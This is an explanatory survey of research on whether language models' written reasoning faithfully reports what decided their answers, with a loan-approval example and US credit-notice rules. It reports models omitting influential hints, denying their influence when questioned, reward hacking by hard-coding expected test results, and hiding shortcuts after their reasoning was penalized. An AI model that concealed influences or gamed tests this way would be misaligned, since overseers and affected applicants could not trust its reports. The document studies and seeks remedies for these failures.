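The addition example does not fit because the explanation mentions both numbers, so it omits no information that decided the answer. The explanation is wrong because it describes a method the model didn't use. The model also wrote the explanation after answering, so it isn't a chain of thought.

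This method, called circuit tracing, can find the exact step where a hint enters a calculation, but it is laborious and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. They also had a clear guess about what they would find in the cosine problem, and an auditor may not have one. Their method can't explain why the model attended to the user's answer.

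Researchers can test such tools on a model with a known omission. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained the small model Gemma 3 1B to use hints without mentioning them. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, so the hints must have decided most of its answers. They then looked for unusual activity in the retrained model using a network trained on the original Gemma, of the same kind that supplies the features in a replacement model.

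### How researchers train and test a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. Researchers collect traces with known labels, such as whether the hint changed the answer, and record the activations at one layer and one position in the text. In the simplest kind of probe, they average the activations for each label and subtract one average from the other:

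w = (average when the hint changed the answer) − (average when it did not).

Suppose activations contained only two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (3, 1) for traces that depend on the hint and (1, 1) for traces that don't. The difference between these averages, w, is (2, 0), so only the first number affects the score. A new trace with activations (2.8, 4) scores 2 × 2.8 + 0 × 4 = 5.6, and one with (1.2, 4) scores 2.4, so the probe rates the first trace as more likely to depend on the hint.

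The probe then has to work on questions outside its training set, because with thousands of numbers and only a few hundred examples, it can fit almost any set of labels. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a trace would mention a hint. Every probe had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on its training examples, but the probes for individual types of hint scored only 0.61 to 0.70 on new GPQA science questions.

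Even those scores are somewhat too high, because the researchers tried every layer and reported the one that did best on the test questions. Angdembay and colleagues corrected for this kind of selection by shuffling the labels at random, fitting probes at every layer again and keeping the best score. If they shuffle the labels B times and k of the shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, then

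p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

With 200 shuffles and no matches, p is 1/201, or about 0.005. Researchers also need to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the question, since a probe might just detect hard questions.

### Probes compared with a judge

In Mirtaheri and Belkin's reading test, a probe applied before the model had written anything did as well as GPT-5-nano. They trained probes on activations from Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They labeled a response as motivated by the hint if the model switched to the hinted option, and as merely agreeing with the hint if the model had already chosen that option without it. They trained and tested the probes on different questions.

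A probe applied at the end of the trace did better than the judge, though by a smaller margin for Llama. In one case, Qwen changed its answer to a science question from A to B when metadata named B. The judge classified the answer as not motivated by the hint, but the probe scored it 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

The probes applied before the trace also had the harder task of predicting whether the model would resist a hint or change its answer because of it. Their AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

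A probe could make these early predictions even if the model had not already decided to follow the hint and write the trace to justify it. If the activations contain both the answer the model is leaning toward and the option the hint names, the probe could simply detect that the two differ. Cox and colleagues used activations from just before the trace to predict models' answers to two-option questions without hints. The AUROC was above 0.9 on most tasks, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning tended to help most. A probe that detects the difference would help an auditor predict what the model would have answered without the hint, but it wouldn't show whether the hint worked through the written steps.

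Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. In one layer of Qwen, on MMLU questions with an expert's opinion as the hint, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the trace. In the middle of the trace, its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The hint may still have affected the model during the dip, because it remained in the prompt and the model could use it at any point.

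It is unclear how well these probes would detect correct-but-incomplete explanations, because the results combine hints toward right options with hints toward wrong ones. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process correct hints differently.

### Training on one kind of omission and testing on another

An auditor can't label real traces by planting hints, so a useful probe has to work on cases unlike its training examples. Angdembay and colleagues tested this on traces from *FaithCoT-Bench*, which experts had labeled by reading them. They first trained and tested probes on the expert labels, treating right and wrong answers separately.

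| Traces | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.709 (p = 0.01–0.03) | 0.616 (p = 0.32) |
| Right answers | 0.759 (p = 0.19) | 0.701 (p = 0.014) |

The numbers are AUROCs for the best layer. Under a stricter test that chose the layer using only training data, Llama's score on wrong answers was 0.67. The expert labels were detectable on wrong answers in Llama and on right answers in Qwen. This doesn't show that the two models work differently. Llama's score on right answers is higher than Qwen's, but it comes from only 26 unfaithful traces and could easily be due to chance. In both models, probes trained on right answers failed on wrong ones, and vice versa.

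Expert labels are scarce, so the researchers also produced two larger sets of traces. For the first, they gave a model the correct answer to a mathematics problem and instructed it to write a justification. The second was the hinted traces they had also used to test text classifiers. Probes could distinguish both kinds from traces in which the model had solved the problem by itself. They detected the instructed justifications in all seven models tested, and they detected the hinted traces with AUROCs of 0.752 for Llama and 0.835 for Qwen.

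The table shows how the same probes did on the traces labeled by experts, averaged over all layers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed justifications | Wrong answers | 0.431 | Not reported |
| Instructed justifications | Right answers | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| Hinted mathematics traces | Wrong answers | 0.616 | 0.484 |
| Hinted mathematics traces | Right answers | 0.555 | 0.425 |

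Only the 0.616 result was significantly above chance (p = 0.017). When Angdembay and colleagues used hinted traces from logic questions instead, the probes worked on the expert-labeled traces for Qwen but not for Llama. They treat that result as exploratory.

One likely reason the instructed justifications were such poor training material is that a model told to justify an answer has an openly assigned task and may write in a recognizable style, though the experiments don't establish this. A probe can learn that style without learning anything about undisclosed influences. In the hinted traces, nobody asked for a justification. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that in both these traces and the experts' unfaithful wrong answers, the written reasoning did not produce the answer the model would have reached alone. They acknowledge that this is only an interpretation for the expert-labeled traces.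 Difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because a probe trained on the questions alone did not transfer.

The expert labels are also an odd target because they rest on visible faults, so a probe could contradict them and still correctly detect a hidden influence. All the hinted traces end in right answers, yet the probes transferred only to traces with wrong answers. No transfer result was clearly above chance for right answers, which matter most for correct-but-incomplete explanations.

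These probes are also limited because the researchers recorded activations without the hint or instruction, feeding only the question and the finished trace back through the model. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has processed, so two identical traces after the same question would produce identical activations, even if a hint had led to only one of them. The probe can still detect patterns in the text that people and judges miss. On Llama's wrong answers, the probe's scores were almost unrelated to the judge's, and combining the two worked slightly better than the judge alone. Mirtaheri and Belkin avoided the problem of identical traces by recording activations while the hint was still in the prompt.

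### Information that is present but not used

Finding a hint in a model's activations does not show that the hint affected the answer, and the same limit applies to the words that Zaman and Srivastava found using the logit lens. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes identified the hinted option at the end of the trace with more than 86% accuracy in Qwen and Gemma, and accuracy stayed high even when the model had not followed the hint.

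In the loan example, a probe could probably detect which name an application contained, because the name is in the prompt. It would detect the name just as well in approvals that didn't depend on it. The bank would need a probe trained to predict whether the name changed the decision. The bank could get the training labels only by running paired applications, and those would already have shown the bias. The probe might still help find other decisions the name affected, but it wouldn't reveal an influence that nobody had thought to test.

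Outside auditors have a more basic problem, because they can't probe a model unless its developer gives them access to the weights or activations.

### What steering adds

Researchers can test whether a direction in the activations affects a model's output by adding it to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. Cox and colleagues steered models along the direction that predicted the models' answers, and this flipped the answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. The direction therefore affects the answer and does not merely correlate with it. But they kept steering throughout the trace, so the experiment doesn't show that the state before the trace had already determined the answer.

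Cox and colleagues steered models from right answers to wrong ones and then examined the reasoning. Some traces contained a fabricated premise, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others contained true premises but a conclusion that did not follow from them. A careful reader could find either fault. Steering a model from a wrong answer to a right one might instead produce valid steps that do not reveal what changed the answer. Cox and colleagues did not examine that case, which would be closer to a correct-but-incomplete explanation.

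Steering can also target disclosure. In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) used probes to look for hint-influenced passages in the traces of reasoning models. They found that faithfulness corresponds partly to directions in the middle and later layers. Steering along such directions recovered up to 46% of cases, with side effects below 5%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the recovery rate covers only traces that were unfaithful before steering, so if 60 of 100 traces were unfaithful, a 46% rate would fix about 28.

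When Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma-3 12B on GPQA questions with a professor's opinion as the hint, 22% of traces began to mention the hint and 16% stopped mentioning it, a net gain of only 6 percentage points. On MMLU, the same model's rate of mentioning the hint rose from 62% to 89%. Steering had little consistent effect on the two smaller models, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B. How well a probe could predict disclosure on GPQA did not indicate how well steering would work there.

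The MMLU result suggests that using a hint and mentioning it are partly separate. Steering hardly changed how often Gemma-3 12B chose the hinted option (32% before, 35% after), but the share of those answers whose traces omitted the hint fell from 31% to 5%. In most of these cases, the model could evidently mention the hint and still choose the hinted option.

However, Nguyen and colleagues counted any mention of the hint as disclosure, and they did not limit the test to questions where the hint had changed the answer. A steered model may therefore have mentioned the professor in some traces where the opinion did not affect the answer.

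## Trials of remedies: prompting, training and recorded actions

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which most users don't have. But they can change the prompt, and the simplest remedy is to tell the model to report anything that might influence it. Developers can train a model to do this by default. People who build systems around a model can also record its searches and calculations, so they rely less on the model's account of them.

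### Asking for disclosure

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Deep Mehta of Adobe tested 11 models in more than 9,000 trials. The main experiment used MMLU questions with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The hint was either a tag marking the option as verified or a remark that a usually correct user thought it was right. The models answered under three different instructions.

| Instruction | Responses that mention the hint |
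|---|---|
| Think step by step | 394 of 1,908 (20.7%) |
| The same, plus a notice that the reasoning is being monitored | 417 of 1,911 (21.8%) |
| The same, plus an order to check for hints and report them | 1,969 of 1,969 (100%) |

The monitoring notice made no detectable difference (p = 0.38). In another test on some of the models, the rate was at most 39.5% with stronger wordings, such as a warning that hidden influences would be flagged, compared with 33.2% without them. With about 220 responses per wording, the 95% interval for the largest gain is about −3 to 15 percentage points. Because that interval includes zero, the test doesn't establish that such warnings help, although Mehta recommends them.

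After each response to the first two instructions, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. With the plain instruction, models reported noticing the hint 99.4% of the time, and Mehta concludes that they had deliberately left it out. But the prompt is still in the conversation, so a model can find a hint there that played no part in its first response. Mehta also acknowledges that the question may have encouraged models to say yes.

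Admitting to noticing a hint is also different from admitting to using it. With the first two instructions, 3,008 responses did not mention the hint, but only 382 of these (13%) chose the hinted option. In the rest, the hint had not determined the answer. For example, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the meaning of GDP, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag.

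The 382 responses matter more to an auditor. Mehta classifies 65 of them as revealing the hint after the follow-up question and 317 as denying it. Since models denied noticing a hint only about 33 times in these two conditions, most of the 317 probably denied that the hint influenced the answer. If so, asking afterward usually fails when the hint may have decided the answer.

Models ordered to report hints did so in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%) in which the question contained no hint. At that rate, if 1% of real prompts contained a hint and models always reported it, only about 1.5% of reports would be genuine. In another comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% without the order to 27.7% with it, and the share of responses that chose the hinted wrong option rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suggests that discussing a hint makes it more salient. The wording may also have contributed, because models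 had to state whether they would "follow or ignore" the hint, which presents following it as an acceptable choice. The two groups' questions may also have differed in difficulty.

The 68.2% figure is probably too high. Mehta found reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice" and did not check the results by hand. That search would apparently count "I don't notice any hints" as a report. The 100% figure is also less impressive for this reason, since a model told to check for hints is likely to use the word.

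The instruction worked somewhat less well in a test with seven kinds of hint, where models reported 85% to 90% of the hints. All seven kinds still pointed to an answer, and the instruction was to look for hints, suggested answers and metadata tags. A loan applicant's name is none of these, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a model to report that the name influenced its decision.

### Training models to disclose hints

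In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to make disclosure a habit by teaching Llama 3.1 8B to disclose two kinds of hint: a black square beside an option, and an earlier answer attributed to the model. They were concerned with reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training in a way the designers did not intend.

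The researchers asked Llama MMLU questions with and without a hint and looked for cases where the hint changed the answer but the trace didn't mention it. For each case, they had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the trace Llama had written without the hint so that it gave the hint as the reason for the new answer. In one example, the original trace concludes that a state law against buying from companies that trade with Cuba is unconstitutional. The edited version cites an earlier response pointing to option B as the reason for calling the law constitutional. The researchers then trained Llama on the edited traces. These traces gave Llama examples of disclosing a hint, but they did not describe its own computation, which nobody had examined.

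The researchers next used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, to encourage hacking. The model earned a reward for choosing a wrong option whenever one of seven hints pointed to it. They compared it with a model that had no disclosure training and with one they had trained to ignore hints. Their main measure was the share of all responses that followed a hint without disclosing it:

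(1 − disclosure rate) × rate of following the hint.

The table gives averages for the five hints that were not part of the disclosure training.

| Earlier training | Disclosure before rewards | Disclosure after rewards | Undisclosed hint-following before | Undisclosed hint-following after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| To disclose hints | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |
| To ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |

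After training that rewarded using hints, all three models followed them at least 99% of the time, so they differed only in how often they disclosed it. Before that training, the model taught to ignore hints had the fewest cases of undisclosed use because it seldom followed a hint. Teaching a model to ignore hints may therefore be the better remedy if later training does not reward using them.

Although the five hints were new to the disclosure training, the model had seen them during reinforcement learning. A separate run tested generalization more strictly by leaving three hints out of both stages. On those three, the disclosure-trained model mentioned the hint in 74% of the cases where it had an effect. It followed a hint without disclosing it in 15% of its responses, compared with 63% for the model without disclosure training. Disclosure carried over to the new hints, but Turpin and colleagues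 describe them as fairly similar to the old ones. Every hint suggested a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, so the experiment did not test disclosure of correct hints or of factors such as an applicant's name.

Like Chua and Evans, the researchers checked for indiscriminate disclosure. They averaged how often the model disclosed a hint that had affected its answer and how often it did not claim an influence when the hint had none. A model that always claimed an influence would score 50%. The trained model scored 68% before reinforcement learning and peaked at 77% during it, then fell to 57% as it began mentioning hints almost every time. Such frequent disclosure was accurate in an environment where hints nearly always decided the answer, but elsewhere it would give an auditor many false alarms.

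The disclosures also became less informative. Early ones mostly gave both the hinted answer and the one the model would otherwise have chosen. Later ones were more like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which leaves out what the model would have answered without the hint.

Turpin and colleagues advise developers not to penalize a model for the hacks it discloses, because it may learn to conceal them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty on shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

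Another approach is to improve the prompt and leave the model unchanged. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a program called GEPA searched for prompts that earned more reward. The prompts that led to frequent hacking tended to describe the hack in detail, whereas models that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning generally mentioned it only in passing. An auditor could read such a prompt to find a strategy that applies to many inputs, but the prompt wouldn't show which part of a particular input determined the answer.

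### Training models to rely on the trace

A model might disclose more if it relied more on its written reasoning. Anthropic researchers tested this idea after noticing that traces omitting a hint had seldom helped the model reach its answer. They trained Claude on harder tasks, which they expected to require more use of the trace. Disclosure rose at first but soon leveled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*.

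Jia and colleagues kept the tasks and rewards the same but changed how the model learns from them. In the usual method, the model writes several responses to each problem, a program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better ones more likely. This can strengthen a direct path from a hint in the prompt to the answer. They tried four ways to weaken that path. One stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the update is calculated. Another, CoT Gradient, lets only the text of the trace contribute directly to the update and gave the most consistent results.

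They first trained a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With the usual method, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but few of its traces contained the guessed number. All four changes made the number appear more often. The researchers then altered the guess in either the prompt or the trace to see which affected the answer more. The prompt had more effect after the usual training, but after training with CoT Gradient, the trace had about as much effect as the prompt, or more.

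In another experiment, larger Gemma models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing a set of visible tests. With every training method, the models learned to cheat by writing code that listed the expected results. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After the usual training, the traces discussed ordinary problems such as empty inputs and almost never revealed the list. With CoT Gradient, the list usually appeared in the trace as well as the code, so a reader could see the cheating.

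Jia and colleagues also tested whether the benefit extended to hints that were absent from training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only afterward. CoT Gradient and the usual method produced models that followed these hints about equally often. Among the responses that followed a hint, the rate of "implicit" disclosure reached about 90% with CoT Gradient but declined with the usual method.

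This test is stricter than the one by Turpin and colleagues because the training contained no hints, but implicit disclosure is a weak standard. In the arithmetic experiment, a trace counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number. The library trace would pass by that rule because it ends with 35 + 7 = 42, even though it never mentions the user's guess. If the mathematics experiment used the same rule, much of the 90% could consist of such traces. Explicit disclosure stayed stable with CoT Gradient but did not rise, while the usual method reduced it.

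The training also aims to make a model rely on its written reasoning, not to make it disclose what influenced that reasoning. If a model stops copying the guess of 42 and instead lets the guess influence its choice between addition and subtraction, it relies more on its written reasoning, yet its explanation is still correct but incomplete. The researchers say their methods need testing on larger models and subtler shortcuts.

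### Recorded actions

Richards and colleagues prefer recorded actions to chains of thought, though they accept that such records may contain errors and omissions. They argue that the records still give a lower bound on faithfulness because the system did carry out the recorded steps. If the surrounding software keeps the log, the model can't add a search that never happened.

But a recorded step may have had no effect on the answer. A log can show that a calculator added 35 and 7, but not why the model chose addition or whether it used the result. The user's guess could have influenced the choice of calculation just as it influenced the written steps. The system did at least what the log records, but the log doesn't establish what determined the answer.

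The difference matters more when a system retrieves documents. Suppose a bank's assistant looks up an applicant's income statement and credit report, along with a news article about the applicant's employer, and then recommends approval. It cites the income statement and credit report, which both support approval. The log lists all three documents but doesn't show whether the article determined the recommendation. The model may not mention the article either, since models disclose an influence less often when it reaches them through a tool.

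A complete log still narrows down what could have decided the answer. The prompt and tool results contain all the text the assistant received about the case, so anything from the case file that decided the answer must be in them. The log has to include the full contents of the documents, because titles alone would not show which version of a page the assistant read or what it contained.

Richards and colleagues also want to compare recorded steps with solutions that human experts have broken into parts. They cite FanOutQA, a dataset that includes such solutions but covers only one type of question. The comparison could reveal that the assistant never checked the credit report, but it would not help if the assistant retrieved everything an expert would and then based its recommendation on the article.

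### The rerun test

To find out whether the article mattered, the bank can run the same application many times with the article and many times without it. Suppose the assistant recommends approval in 40 of 50 runs with the article and 15 of 50 without it. The difference is

40/50 − 15/50 = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50.

The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.80 × 0.20/50 + 0.30 × 0.70/50) ≈ 0.086.

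The 95% interval is therefore 0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.086, or about 0.33 to 0.67. Combining Wilson intervals gives 0.31 to 0.64. By either method, the article made a large difference. If the article never turns an approval into a refusal, about 25 of the 40 approvals depended on it, although the test can't show which ones.

The other documents must stay the same in every run. If the assistant can search again, it may find the same news on another site, and removing the article will then appear to have no effect. The bank should also try replacing the article with an irrelevant one of similar length, because any change to the material might alter some recommendations.

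Small effects take many runs to detect. If the assistant approves about half the time and an item changes that rate by 5 percentage points, the bank would need roughly 1,600 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

The test can also miss an item when other evidence is enough to produce the same answer. If two articles report the same news, the bank may have to remove both to see a change, and with 20 documents there are 190 pairs to test. Turpin and colleagues had a related problem with hints, because a model that already favors the hinted option gives the same answer when the hint is removed. In their final evaluation, they solved this by changing which option the hint pointed to and checking whether the answer changed with it. The bank could similarly replace an article about the employer's expansion with one about layoffs. If the recommendation changes with the news,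 the assistant is using the article, even if it would have approved the loan without any article.

A more basic limit of the rerun test is that someone has to name the suspected item first. A log lets investigators test each document in turn, but the deciding factor could be a phrase inside a document or a surname that appears in all of them. Automated searches with paired inputs can suggest such factors, but they leave any others untested.

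### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give their specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, a lender that uses a scoring system must give the actual reasons even if the applicant may not see why a factor such as the age of a car matters.

A reason can be true and still fail this standard. Suppose a lender refuses an application because of the applicant's debts. If the application also lacks some information but contains enough for a decision, the lender can't give the missing information as the reason, because it didn't lead to the refusal.

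The same principle applies when a lender combines a scoring system with human review. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but the reviewer refuses the loan, the stated reasons must come from the review. A low mark for some factor at the scoring stage may be accurate, but the applicant passed that stage despite it.

Suppose a language model refuses a loan and its trace cites the applicant's short employment history. The history is short, and a lender could reasonably refuse on that ground. But in repeated runs, lengthening the employment history makes no difference, while making the applicant's car newer turns most of the refusals into approvals. A notice that gave only the employment history would not meet the standard, because the age of the car was the principal reason. If both factors had been principal reasons, the notice would still fail because it would omit the car's age.
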